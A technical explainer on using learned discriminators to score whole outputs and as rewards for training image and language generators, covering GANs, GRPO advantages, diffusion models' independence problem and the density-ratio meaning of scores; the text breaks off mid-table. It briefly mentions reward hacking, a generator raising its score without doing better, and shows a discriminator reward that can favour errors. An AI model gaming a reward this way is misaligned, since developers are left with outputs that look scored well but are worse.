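# Learned discriminators as evaluators of whole outputs and as reward or oversight signals

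## What a generator, a discriminator and a reward are

A discriminator is a model that learns to tell a generator's outputs from reference outputs. The generator is the model being trained, and the reference outputs come from people or a stronger model. The discriminator takes a complete output, such as an image, an essay or a program, and returns one number, roughly the probability that it is a reference output. Researchers first used that number to train image generators and later tried it as a reward for models that write text and code. The number is attractive for evaluation because it scores the whole output, so it can be low when the parts do not fit together, even if each part would pass by itself.

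A program with two functions shows the kind of fault at issue:

```python
def impulse(thrust_lbf, seconds):
    return thrust_lbf * seconds

def velocity_change(impulse, mass_kg):
    return impulse / mass_kg
```

Each function is correct on its own, but the two use different units. `impulse` multiplies force by time and returns pound-force seconds. `velocity_change` divides impulse by mass, which gives metres per second only if the impulse is in newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so for a thrust of 10 pounds-force over 20 seconds on a 600-kilogram craft, the program returns 0.33 metres per second instead of 1.48.

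NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a mismatch of this sort. One team used English units and the other used metric units for a key spacecraft operation, according to *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a statement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The software requirements specified metric units, and NASA (2009) attributed the loss to a verification process that did not confirm that the navigation software met those requirements.

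Suppose a language model wrote the two functions, and its developers want to train it not to write such programs. What kind of training signal would reflect the mismatch?

### Losses that add up over parts

A training algorithm handles an output as a collection of parts, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text. The usual way to train a generator is to compare each part with the matching part of a reference output and add up the results to get a per-component loss.

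For images, the standard example is squared error, $\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the reference image and $\hat{y}_i$ is its value in the generated one. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) points out that per-pixel losses treat each output pixel as conditionally independent of all others, given the input. A pixel adds the same amount to the loss whatever its neighbours look like.

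For text the standard example is cross-entropy: at each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the reference text. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Supervised fine-tuning applies this loss to an existing language model, using prompts that come with reference answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, writes the objective as

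$$\mathcal{J}_{SFT}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,o \sim P_{sft}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question and $o$ is its reference answer, both drawn from the fine-tuning data $P_{sft}$. The answer has $|o|$ tokens, $o_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $o_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The generator has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability it gives to the next token. Training raises this average, which is the same as lowering the cross-entropy.

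The token loss captures much more of how the parts of an output fit together than the pixel loss does. Each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens, and the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence, by the chain rule that *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) sets out for models of this type. A model that fitted its reference programs perfectly would therefore also have learned that their functions agree on units. But supervised fine-tuning scores only reference programs, with reference text before every token, so no term of the objective includes the generator's own mixed-unit program.

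### The adversarial game

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, does score what the generator produces. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set it up as a game, in the mathematical sense, between two neural networks with opposed objectives. They liken the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks act on a single quantity, the value function:

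$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In this expression, $x$ is a reference output and $p_{data}$ is the distribution of reference outputs. The generator turns random noise $z$, drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, into an output $G(z)$. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output in brackets is a reference output. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many draws. $\min_G \max_D$ means that training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's parameters to lower it.

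Both terms are logarithms of numbers below one, so $V$ is never above zero. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.9 to every reference output and 0.2 to every generated one. Then $V = \log 0.9 + \log 0.8 = -0.33$. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time, $V$ falls to $2\log 0.5 = -1.39$. In the ideal game, with no limit on what either function can represent, Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the end point, and that the generator then reproduces the reference distribution exactly. (Against a generator that stays fixed, the best possible discriminator's output depends only on the density ratio: how probable an output is under the reference distribution, divided by its probability under the generator.)

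In practice, training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The algorithm draws a batch of reference outputs and a batch of noise vectors, runs the noise through the generator, and adjusts the discriminator to label both batches more accurately. After $k$ such steps, it draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator once, keeping the discriminator fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before every generator step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would cause overfitting.

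In practice, they also changed the generator's objective. Early in training, generated outputs are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ becomes almost flat. When $D(G(z)) = 0.01$, for example, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ has size 0.01, while the slope of $\log D$ is 0.99. Both slopes are measured with respect to the raw number that the discriminator's last layer converts into a probability. Training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead keeps the same fixed point and provides a much stronger signal early in training.

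The proof about the end point does not apply to real networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the game is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold. Alternating updates are a practical method with no guarantee of convergence.

Two variations matter for language models. The first is giving the discriminator the prompt as well as the answer. A generator that answers prompts needs this kind of discriminator, because otherwise a fluent answer to a different question would score just as high. Isola and colleagues do this for images, writing $D(x, y)$ for the score of output $y$ given input $x$. The second variation is when the discriminator trains. A GAN's discriminator is co-trained, meaning it keeps learning as the generator changes,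 while a frozen discriminator finishes training before the generator starts training against it.

### Why sampled text blocks the gradient

With images, the discriminator's score can be used both to rank outputs and to work out how to improve them. Pixel values are continuous and every step from the generator's parameters to the score is differentiable, so we can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the score. Backpropagation extends this calculation to the generator's parameters.

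Text breaks this chain because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then a sampling step picks one. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the probabilities slightly, but the token picked either stays the same or jumps to a different one, for example from "pounds" to "newtons". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the same obstacle for the discriminator's feedback. Guidance to change an output slightly makes little sense when the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to the slight change.

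Goodfellow lists three ways around the problem. Developers can replace the hard choice of a token with a smooth approximation (the concrete distribution, or Gumbel-softmax), or have the generator produce continuous word vectors that are later decoded into words. The third option is REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. The discriminator's score therefore doesn't have to serve as a reward, but reinforcement learning is the direct solution for developers who want the generator to keep sampling ordinary tokens.

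Yu and colleagues treat the generator as a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. The tokens written so far are the state, and the next token is the action. The reward comes at the end, when the discriminator scores the finished sequence. To estimate the value of an intermediate token, they let the generator complete the sequence from that point several times and average the discriminator's scores.

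### Policy gradients and GRPO

The policy gradient method turns such a reward into parameter changes. It samples an answer, scores it, and makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse, in proportion to the difference, which is called the advantage. The derivative is taken through the generator's token probabilities and not through the scorer, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number.

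The appendix of *DeepSeekMath* shows that policy-gradient training is close to supervised fine-tuning. Both methods sum the same quantity, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$, the direction in parameter space that makes token $o_t$ more probable. Supervised fine-tuning takes its tokens from reference answers and multiplies each direction by 1, while a policy gradient takes them from the generator's own answers and multiplies each direction by the advantage, which can be negative. If the generator writes a mixed-unit program, training can therefore make that program's tokens less probable.

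"Better than expected" requires an expectation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, learns one with an additional network, typically about as large as the generator. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops that network. For each question the generator writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in that paper), a reward model scores them, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

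$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the generator writes four versions of the velocity program and a discriminator gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, and the square root of that is 0.224. Dividing each deviation by 0.224 gives:

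| Answer | Discriminator's score | Deviation from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Scores of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 would produce the same advantages. The discriminator would rate all four programs as almost certainly from the generator, yet training would still push towards program A as hard as before. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on a completion's value relative to others from the same prompt. If all four scores are equal, every deviation is zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

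When the reward comes only at the end, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. If program D is the one that mixes units, the update makes all its tokens less probable, including those in the function that was correct. A score for the whole output can reflect an error without showing where it is. Training can single out the mismatch only over many samples, in which correct functions also appear in high-scoring programs.

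GRPO also inherits PPO's clip, which limits how far each token's probability can usefully move in one update. It normally includes a KL penalty too, which discourages the generator from drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of itself, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average, over the generator's own outputs, of the logarithm of their current probability divided by their probability under the earlier copy. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, so a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the reward by $\beta \log 2$, or $0.69\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, and *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. The penalty is used to restrain reward hacking, in which the generator gets a higher score without doing better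 at what the score was meant to measure. Some recent work omits it, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in training models to use tools for mathematics.

### Other sources of reward

GRPO does not depend on where the rewards come from. A reward model is any learned function that scores outputs for reinforcement learning, so a discriminator used this way is a reward model.

A preference reward model learns from human comparisons. People mark the better of two outputs, and the model is trained to give scores that predict their choices. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that output $a$ beats output $b$ is $e^{r_a}/(e^{r_a}+e^{r_b})$. If $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, the model predicts that people choose $a$ 73% of the time. The survey groups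 discriminators under learning from demonstrations, which uses examples and doesn't require anyone to compare outputs.

A verifier checks whether an output is correct, such as by running unit tests or comparing the output with a known answer. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, the reward is 1 if the response is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. A learned verifier is a model trained to check correctness. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate outputs, without any training against the generator.

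Each of these would evaluate the velocity program differently. Unit tests that call `impulse` and `velocity_change` separately would pass it; a test exposes the error only if it runs them together and compares the result with a velocity that someone has calculated correctly. A preference reward model would give the program a lower score if the people who produced its training data had noticed errors of this kind, and an LLM judge would do so if it happened to detect the conflict. A discriminator can learn to detect the error without tests or annotators if the reference programs seldom mix units, the generator mixes them more often, and the discriminator has enough capacity to learn the difference. It will also learn any other regular difference between the two sets of programs, including the style of the comments.

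## What a score for the whole output detects that per-component losses miss

The argument for scoring whole outputs comes from image generation. Isola and colleagues built pix2pix, which turns one kind of image into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. A per-pixel loss treats pixels as independent, so it cannot penalise a bad combination of individually plausible pixels. A discriminator that receives the input and the finished image can penalise such combinations. Isola and colleagues call this a structured loss, meaning one that penalises the joint configuration of an output, and claim that a learned structured loss can, in theory, penalise any structure that differs between output and reference.

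Per-pixel losses produce blurry images in practice. If an edge could plausibly lie in several places, the image with the lowest squared error is the average of the possibilities. Absolute error (L1) has a similar effect on colour, because it is lowest at the median of the plausible values, which tends to be greyish. A discriminator can learn that real photographs are seldom blurred or grey.

Isola and colleagues compared losses by training generators to produce photographs of street scenes from label maps, which mark each pixel as road, car, building or another class. They then ran a separate labelling network on each generated photograph and counted how many pixels it assigned to the same class as the original map.

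| Training loss | Share of pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| L1 | 0.42 |
| Discriminator without the label map | 0.22 |
| Discriminator with the label map | 0.57 |
| L1 and discriminator without the label map | 0.64 |
| L1 and discriminator with the label map | 0.66 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 |

The discriminator without the label map did badly because any realistic street scene scored well, and the generator collapsed into producing nearly the same picture for every input. Adding an L1 loss fixed this because it compares the output to the photograph paired with the input map.

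Results with human viewers were more mixed. Participants saw a real and a generated image for one second each and had to pick out the fake. Aerial photographs generated from maps fooled them on 0.8% of trials with L1 alone and 18.9% with L1 plus a discriminator. For maps generated from photographs, the figures were 2.8% and 6.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. L1 alone was best at producing label maps from photographs, labelling 86% of pixels correctly, against 74% for the discriminator alone and 83% for the two together. Isola and colleagues suggest that this is because the goal is less ambiguous. A photograph has roughly one correct label map, whereas a label map fits many photographs, and the parts of a generated photograph have to fit together as one of them.

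### An example with two bits

In the smallest case of this problem, each output is an image with two pixels, and the reference outputs are 00 and 11, equally often. A generator that always outputs 00 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so 1 on average. A grey image with both pixels at 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The grey image therefore has the lowest loss, even though it never occurs in the data. Under L1, the valid image 00, the grey image and the mismatched image 01 all have an average loss of 1.

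Suppose the generator now outputs probabilities and is trained with cross-entropy. If it predicts each bit independently, its lowest possible loss is $2\log 2 = 1.386$ nats, which it reaches by giving each value a probability of one half. It then generates 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so half its outputs are invalid. A model of the joint distribution can give each valid pair a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. The loss reflects the difference between the two models, but no setting of the independent model's parameters can remove it.

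The best possible discriminator returns an output's reference probability divided by the sum of its reference and generator probabilities. This equals $0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$ for a valid pair and 0 for an invalid one. A discriminator that received only one of the bits would always return one half, because each bit is 0 half the time in both sets.

Stoller, Ewert and Dixon (2019), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks from Incomplete Observations using Factorised Discriminators*, write the density ratio for the whole output as a product of one ratio per part and a factor for the dependencies between parts. In the two-bit example, every per-part ratio is 1, and the dependency factor is 2 for matching bits and 0 for mismatched ones. In a test with real data, they stacked two handwritten digits in one image, with the two matching 90% of the time. A generator trained without the discriminator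 for dependencies in the real data drew good digits but paired them badly. When the digits matched only 10% of the time, which is about chance, leaving that discriminator out did little harm.

Learning the dependencies takes complete examples, however. An ordinary GAN with few training pairs introduced false dependencies between digits that should have been unrelated.

### The chain-rule objection

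An autoregressive language model, which generates text from left to right, solves the two-bit example with its token loss alone. It gives each value of the first bit a probability of one half, then repeats that bit with probability 1. The loss is 0.693 for the first bit and 0 for the second, and their sum equals the joint loss. By the chain rule, the summed token loss equals the joint loss for longer outputs too.

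This objection is correct, so the pix2pix argument does not apply to ordinary language models. Isola and colleagues criticise losses that treat the parts of an output as independent, and an autoregressive model does not assume independence. One can still argue for discriminators, but the argument has to rest on the ways a trained model fails to match its reference distribution.

One shortfall is that errors compound, because a model trained only on reference text has to continue its own text, mistakes included. Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, list this accumulated error, or exposure bias, among the long-standing drawbacks of left-to-right generation. In a three-bit version of the example, the reference outputs are 000 and 111. Neither starts with 01, so the token loss does not constrain what the model writes after 01. If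 the model samples that prefix by a rare mistake, the third bit could be anything.

A discriminator does score such outputs, and reinforcement learning can then make the original mistake less likely. But the benefit comes from training on the generator's own text, which is also possible with other signals, such as unit tests or a token-by-token comparison with a stronger model's probabilities on that text.

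Limited capacity is another shortfall. A model that cannot represent the reference distribution has to compromise, and the objective determines how. The independent two-bit generator is an extreme case: cross-entropy leaves it with half its outputs invalid. Suppose instead that reinforcement learning trains it against a frozen discriminator that returns 2/3 for valid pairs and 0 for invalid ones. Its average reward is 2/3 times the probability that the bits match, and it can raise that probability to 1 by always writing 00. All its outputs are then valid, but it never writes 11, and for that its cross-entropy would be infinite. A developer who only needs working programs may accept the trade, whereas one who needs the full variety of the reference outputs would not. (If the discriminator were co-trained, its ideal score for 00 would fall to 1/3 and its ideal score for 11 would rise to 1,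 so a generator that still wrote 11 now and then would have a reason to return to it.)

Finally, the token loss can obscure failures that depend on a few tokens. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, independently, and any error breaks the program, then only $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, of its 200-token programs are intact. The token loss contains this information, since 200 tokens at $-\log 0.99$ each add up to 2.01, and $e^{-2.01}$ is 0.13. But the sum also includes harmless uncertainty. If the reference programs use two variable names equally often, the choice between them adds 0.69, which training cannot reduce. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a unit conversion that the reference programs always include, that adds only 0.11, even though one program in ten will be wrong. Training can still fix the conversion, but the fix barely reduces the total loss.

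An ideal discriminator would ignore the variable names, because both sets of programs use them equally often. It would give 0 to programs without the conversion and $1/(1+0.9) = 0.53$ to the others. A real discriminator has to detect one missing factor among 200 tokens, so only a test would show how close it comes to these scores.

### Models that predict several tokens at once

The independence problem returns in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel. Their attraction is speed. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports about 1,200 tokens a second for one of them, a multiple of what comparable autoregressive models reach. Generation starts from a fully masked sequence. At each step, as *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) describes it, the model predicts token probabilities for all masked positions, samples tokens, keeps some and masks the rest again. The standard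 formulation assumes, as *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) states explicitly, that the predictions are independent across positions given the current partly masked text.

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt with two possible answers, "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars". A model that fills in both words at once can produce "Harry Wars". Better training does not solve this, because even if the predictions for each position are exact, their product is generally not the correct joint distribution.

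Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, measure how much is lost. For a model that produces the whole output $Y$ from input $X$ in a single step, they cite the bound

$$\min_\theta D_{KL}\big(P_{data}(Y|X)\,\|\,P_\theta(Y|X)\big) \;\ge\; \sum_i H(y_i|X) - H(Y|X)$$

The left side is the smallest achievable KL divergence between the data and the model. $H$ is entropy, the lowest possible cross-entropy, so the right side is the lowest cross-entropy for predicting the tokens $y_i$ separately minus the lowest for predicting them jointly. In the two-bit example it is $1.386 - 0.693 = 0.693$, the gap found above. Kang and colleagues extend the bound to several steps and show that it falls to zero when the model commits one token per step. Whether the same trained model has this problem can therefore depend on how many tokens it commits at once.

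They then chose tasks for which they could calculate the bound. When the task is to copy a list or replace the item at a given position, the input determines every output token, so the bound is zero. In shuffling, an item placed in one position can't appear in any other, and the bound grows without limit as the list gets longer. Shuffling two items is the two-bit example with the condition that the parts differ. By their formula, an ideal model has a 31% chance of producing a valid shuffle of six items if it commits two tokens per step, and a 1.5% chance if it commits all six at once.

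Real models behaved as the theory predicted. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model, on list tasks with customers' names. It was almost always right when it decoded one token at a time. With parallel decoding, it stayed accurate at replacing the item at a given position but got worse at shuffling. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, reversed lists almost perfectly but failed at shuffling as the lists grew from 5 to 20 names. Autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing, as one would expect when any order counts as correct, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain Mercury's failure at shuffling.

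How much this matters outside such tests depends on how strongly the tokens of ordinary text depend on each other. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) found strong sequential dependence in a web corpus and in worked solutions to mathematics problems. In the solutions, the dependence increased as the reasoning went on.

Several remedies don't use a score for the whole output. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) predicts which positions depend least on each other and decodes those together. *Rethinking Soft Tokens* feeds soft tokens, which blend the likely candidates, back into the model, and this shifts probability towards "Harry Potter". Plain masked diffusion cannot revise a token once it has been chosen, so another remedy is to mask a doubtful token again later, when more of its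 surroundings are known. Kang and colleagues tried two such methods that need no further training and found no improvement on their list tasks.

### Correcting parallel predictions with a sequence-level score

Xu and colleagues address the independence problem with a score for the complete sequence. They multiply the diffusion model's predictions by a correction:

$$p(x_0 \mid x_t) = \mu(x_0 \mid x_t)\,\frac{\exp(-E(x_0, x_t, t))}{Z(x_t)}$$

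Here $x_t$ is the partly masked text at step $t$, $x_0$ is a candidate for the complete text, and $\mu$ is the product of the diffusion model's independent predictions. The energy $E$ is a single number for the whole candidate, and a lower energy makes the candidate more probable. $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but it cannot be computed directly because it is a sum over about $50{,}000^{1024}$ possible sequences.

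Up to a constant, the ideal energy is minus the logarithm of the density ratio between the true distribution and the diffusion model's, so it contains the same information as an ideal discriminator's output. Noise contrastive estimation, one of the two training methods that Xu and colleagues propose, also works like discriminator training, because the model learns to tell reference sequences from sequences drawn from another distribution.

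Sampling avoids $Z$ altogether. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, sets out the procedure for each step:

1. Draw $k$ complete candidates from the diffusion model.
2. Compute the energy of each candidate.
3. Pick one at random, with weights proportional to $\exp(-E)$.
4. Use the chosen candidate to take one denoising step.

In the two-bit example, invalid pairs have a weight of zero, so the procedure fails only if all the candidates are invalid. That happens half the time with one candidate, a quarter of the time with two, and about 6% of the time with four. The method can only choose among candidates the diffusion model generates, and longer texts with more dependencies need more candidates.

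Xu and colleagues report that their method achieved up to 49% better generative perplexity on language modelling benchmarks than the strongest diffusion baseline with the same number of steps. Generative perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under another language model. Their method could instead match the baseline's quality while sampling 1.3 times as fast.

Their other way of obtaining the energy is to use an existing autoregressive model, which requires no further training. Such a model generates text slowly, but it can score a whole candidate sequence in a single parallel pass by summing the token log-probabilities. So even where independent predictions are a real problem, an ordinary language model can correct for them instead of a discriminator.

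### How much of the output the discriminator covers

A discriminator can only penalise mismatches between parts that it examines together. PatchGAN, the discriminator in pix2pix, classifies each square patch of an image as real or generated and averages the results, so its score is still a per-component loss, with patches rather than pixels as the components. As Isola and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that pixels more than a patch apart are independent.

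They varied the patch size on images of 256 by 256 pixels, using the street scenes and the labelling test described above:

| Patch size in pixels | Share of pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.39 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.65 |
| 70 × 70 | 0.66 |
| 286 × 286 (the whole image) | 0.42 |

Training against a discriminator that judged 16-pixel patches produced sharp images, but with a visible tiling pattern too large to fit in any one patch. Using 70-pixel patches reduced the tiling. A discriminator that covered the whole image gave much worse results, possibly because it has more parameters and is harder to train. All four generators were also trained with an L1 loss to keep the overall layout right. The best-known evidence for structured losses therefore comes from a discriminator that checks local structure, combined with a per-pixel loss.

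The way the discriminator receives the input also matters. *Structured Prediction using cGANs with Fusion Discriminator* (Mahmood, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared two four-layer designs on street scenes. One stacked the label map and the photograph into a single input, and the other processed them in separate branches and repeatedly added the results together. A labelling network's output matched the original map on 76.5% of pixels for the first design and 79.2% for the second.

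In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (2018), Cho, Zhang and colleagues trained separate discriminators for cohesion and coherence in text. The cohesion discriminator scores pairs of consecutive sentences and takes word order into account. The coherence discriminator scores how well a group of sentences continues the preceding group, but it represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors, so it cannot distinguish "the staff thanked the guest" from "the guest thanked the staff".

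One of their examples shows why the range matters. A hotel review complains about the price and a shared bathroom. Its real continuation complains about the beds and the breakfast. A continuation taken from another review praises clean rooms with private bathrooms. The cohesion scores between sentences barely differ, averaging 0.043 within the real continuation and 0.031 within the other. The coherence scores differ much more, at +0.37 for the real continuation and −0.20 for the other.

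Cho and colleagues trained both discriminators on negative examples made by swapping in text from other reviews and by shuffling sentences or words, not on the generator's own mistakes, so the discriminators learned to detect those particular faults. They then froze both discriminators and used them to supply rewards for policy-gradient training of the generator. For cohesion, human judges preferred the new text in 36.4% of comparisons and the original generator's text in 30.5%, and were neutral in the rest. For coherence, the figures were 37.2% and 31.8%. These gains are small, the original generator was weak by current standards, and the judges still preferred human reviews to the new text on both counts.

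### Discriminators as rewards for image generators

Image researchers have recently returned to discriminators as rewards for models that are already capable. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to tell 500 high-quality images from the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. The generator made ten images for each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair for fine-tuning. They then retrained the discriminator on the new generator's output and repeated the cycle. After three rounds, the FID, a distance between the feature statistics of generated and reference images, fell from 72.06 to 63.61. Fourteen volunteers compared images for 50 prompts and preferred those from the fine-tuned model 74.4% of the time.

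This discriminator receives the image without the prompt, so it cannot detect a mismatch between them. This did no visible harm in the quality experiment, where a standard measure of agreement between image and prompt rose slightly, from 0.698 to 0.710. But when Liu and colleagues used safe images as the reference set, the rate of inappropriate images fell from 42% to 18% and agreement with the prompt fell to 0.591. Part of the drop in agreement may be intended, if the model now leaves out unsafe content that a prompt requested.

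*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce images in two or four denoising steps instead of the usual 40 or so. The discriminator takes the prompt as an input and is trained alongside the generator. GRPO uses the discriminator's score as its reward. The discriminator also scores the noisy intermediate images, so each step receives its own advantage. On DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, the four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores 84.65, against 84.55 for the original with 40 steps.

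That headline figure matches the result of a run that added two fixed reward models to the discriminator. With the discriminator as the only reward model, the score was 84.06, slightly below the original. The more informative comparison is with DMD2, an earlier method that also trains a four-step generator against a discriminator but passes the gradient straight through it. DMD2 scored 82.38 in the paper's reproduction, so using the discriminator as a reward as well, together with some changes to the training schedule, added about 1.7 points.

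## What a discriminator's score means

The two-bit example relied on a formula for the best possible discriminator. To derive it, let $p(x)$ be the probability of output $x$ under the reference distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the generator, both for the same prompt. Discriminator training raises the value function $V$ of the adversarial game, to which output $x$ contributes

$$p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

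If nothing limits the discriminator, $D(x)$ can take any value between 0 and 1 for each output separately. The contribution is largest where its derivative, $p/D - q/(1-D)$, is zero. Solving for $D$ gives

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The second expression, the logit, is the number the discriminator computes before converting it to a probability, and it equals the logarithm of the density ratio. An output that is three times as probable under the references as under the generator has $D = 0.75$ and a logit of 1.10, whether the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.0003 and 0.0001.

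The formula assumes equal numbers of reference and generated outputs in training. Training on twice as many generated outputs as reference outputs would lower every logit by $\log 2$ and leave the ranking unchanged. As Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof, the formula does not apply to outputs that neither distribution produces. A real network still scores those outputs, but the training objective does not determine the scores.

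### Typical answers and good answers

The density ratio depends only on how common an output is among the references and in the generator's output, not on its quality. Suppose 99.9% of the reference proofs of a theorem use induction and 0.1% use a geometric argument, and both are valid. If the generator writes the geometric proof 1% of the time, the ideal score for that proof is $0.001/0.011 = 0.09$, because the proof is ten times as common in the generator's output as among the references. If the generator wrote it only 0.01% of the time, the same proof would score 0.91. A valid proof that never occurs among the references scores 0 whenever the generator writes it.

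An error can score well if it is more common in the reference outputs than in the generator's. Suppose 20% of the reference proofs divide by a quantity without checking that it is nonzero, and only 5% of the generator's proofs do. If the two sets don't differ in any other way, a proof with the error scores $0.2/0.25 = 0.8$ and a proof without it scores $0.8/1.75 = 0.46$. Training on this score would teach the generator to omit the check.

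So the score tracks correctness only while the references are correct more often than the generator. Take a discriminator that receives one fact about each answer, whether it is correct, and references that are correct 95% of the time:

| Generator's correct answers | Score for a correct answer | Score for an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.83 |

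When a generator is correct 60% of the time and its references are correct more often, the discriminator's score is a usable but noisy reward for correctness. Once the generator reaches 99% and makes fewer mistakes than the references, the score rewards mistakes, because they now distinguish the references from the generator's outputs. An ideal co-trained discriminator would push the generator's error rate back up to that of the references.

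### How the score depends on the negatives

The outputs that a discriminator learns to tell from the references are its negatives, and changing them changes the score. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work this out for distillation, where a smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers. Their discriminator returns an unbounded score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. It trains on pairs of one reference answer and one generated answer, with the loss $\log(1+e^{r_{gen}-r_{ref}})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the reference answer as the winner of every pair. The best possible score is

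$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the negatives, and $c(x)$ is a constant that the loss leaves open because it depends only on differences between scores. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant has no effect on training. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible answers, each with a nonzero probability under both distributions, and no limit on the discriminator's capacity.

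In their example there are two kinds of answer, A and B. The references are A 80% of the time and the current generator's answers are A 20% of the time. In a pair with one of each, the odds that the A is the reference are $0.8 \times 0.8$ to $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 16 to 1, so A's score exceeds B's by $\log 16 = 2.77$. Now let half the negatives come from earlier versions of the generator, which wrote A and B equally often. The negatives are then 35% A, and the gap shrinks to

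$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65} = \log 7.43 = 2.01$$

The references and the answers are the same in both cases. With only two distinct scores in a group, the gap's size would not even matter to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. With three kinds of answer it can. Ma and colleagues describe a prompt with a correct answer, a hallucinated one and an unhelpful refusal. With illustrative probabilities, and half the negatives in the last column taken from earlier versions, the scores would be as follows:

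| Answer | References | Current generator | Earlier versions | Score, current negatives only | Score, mixed negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hallucinated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −1.25 |

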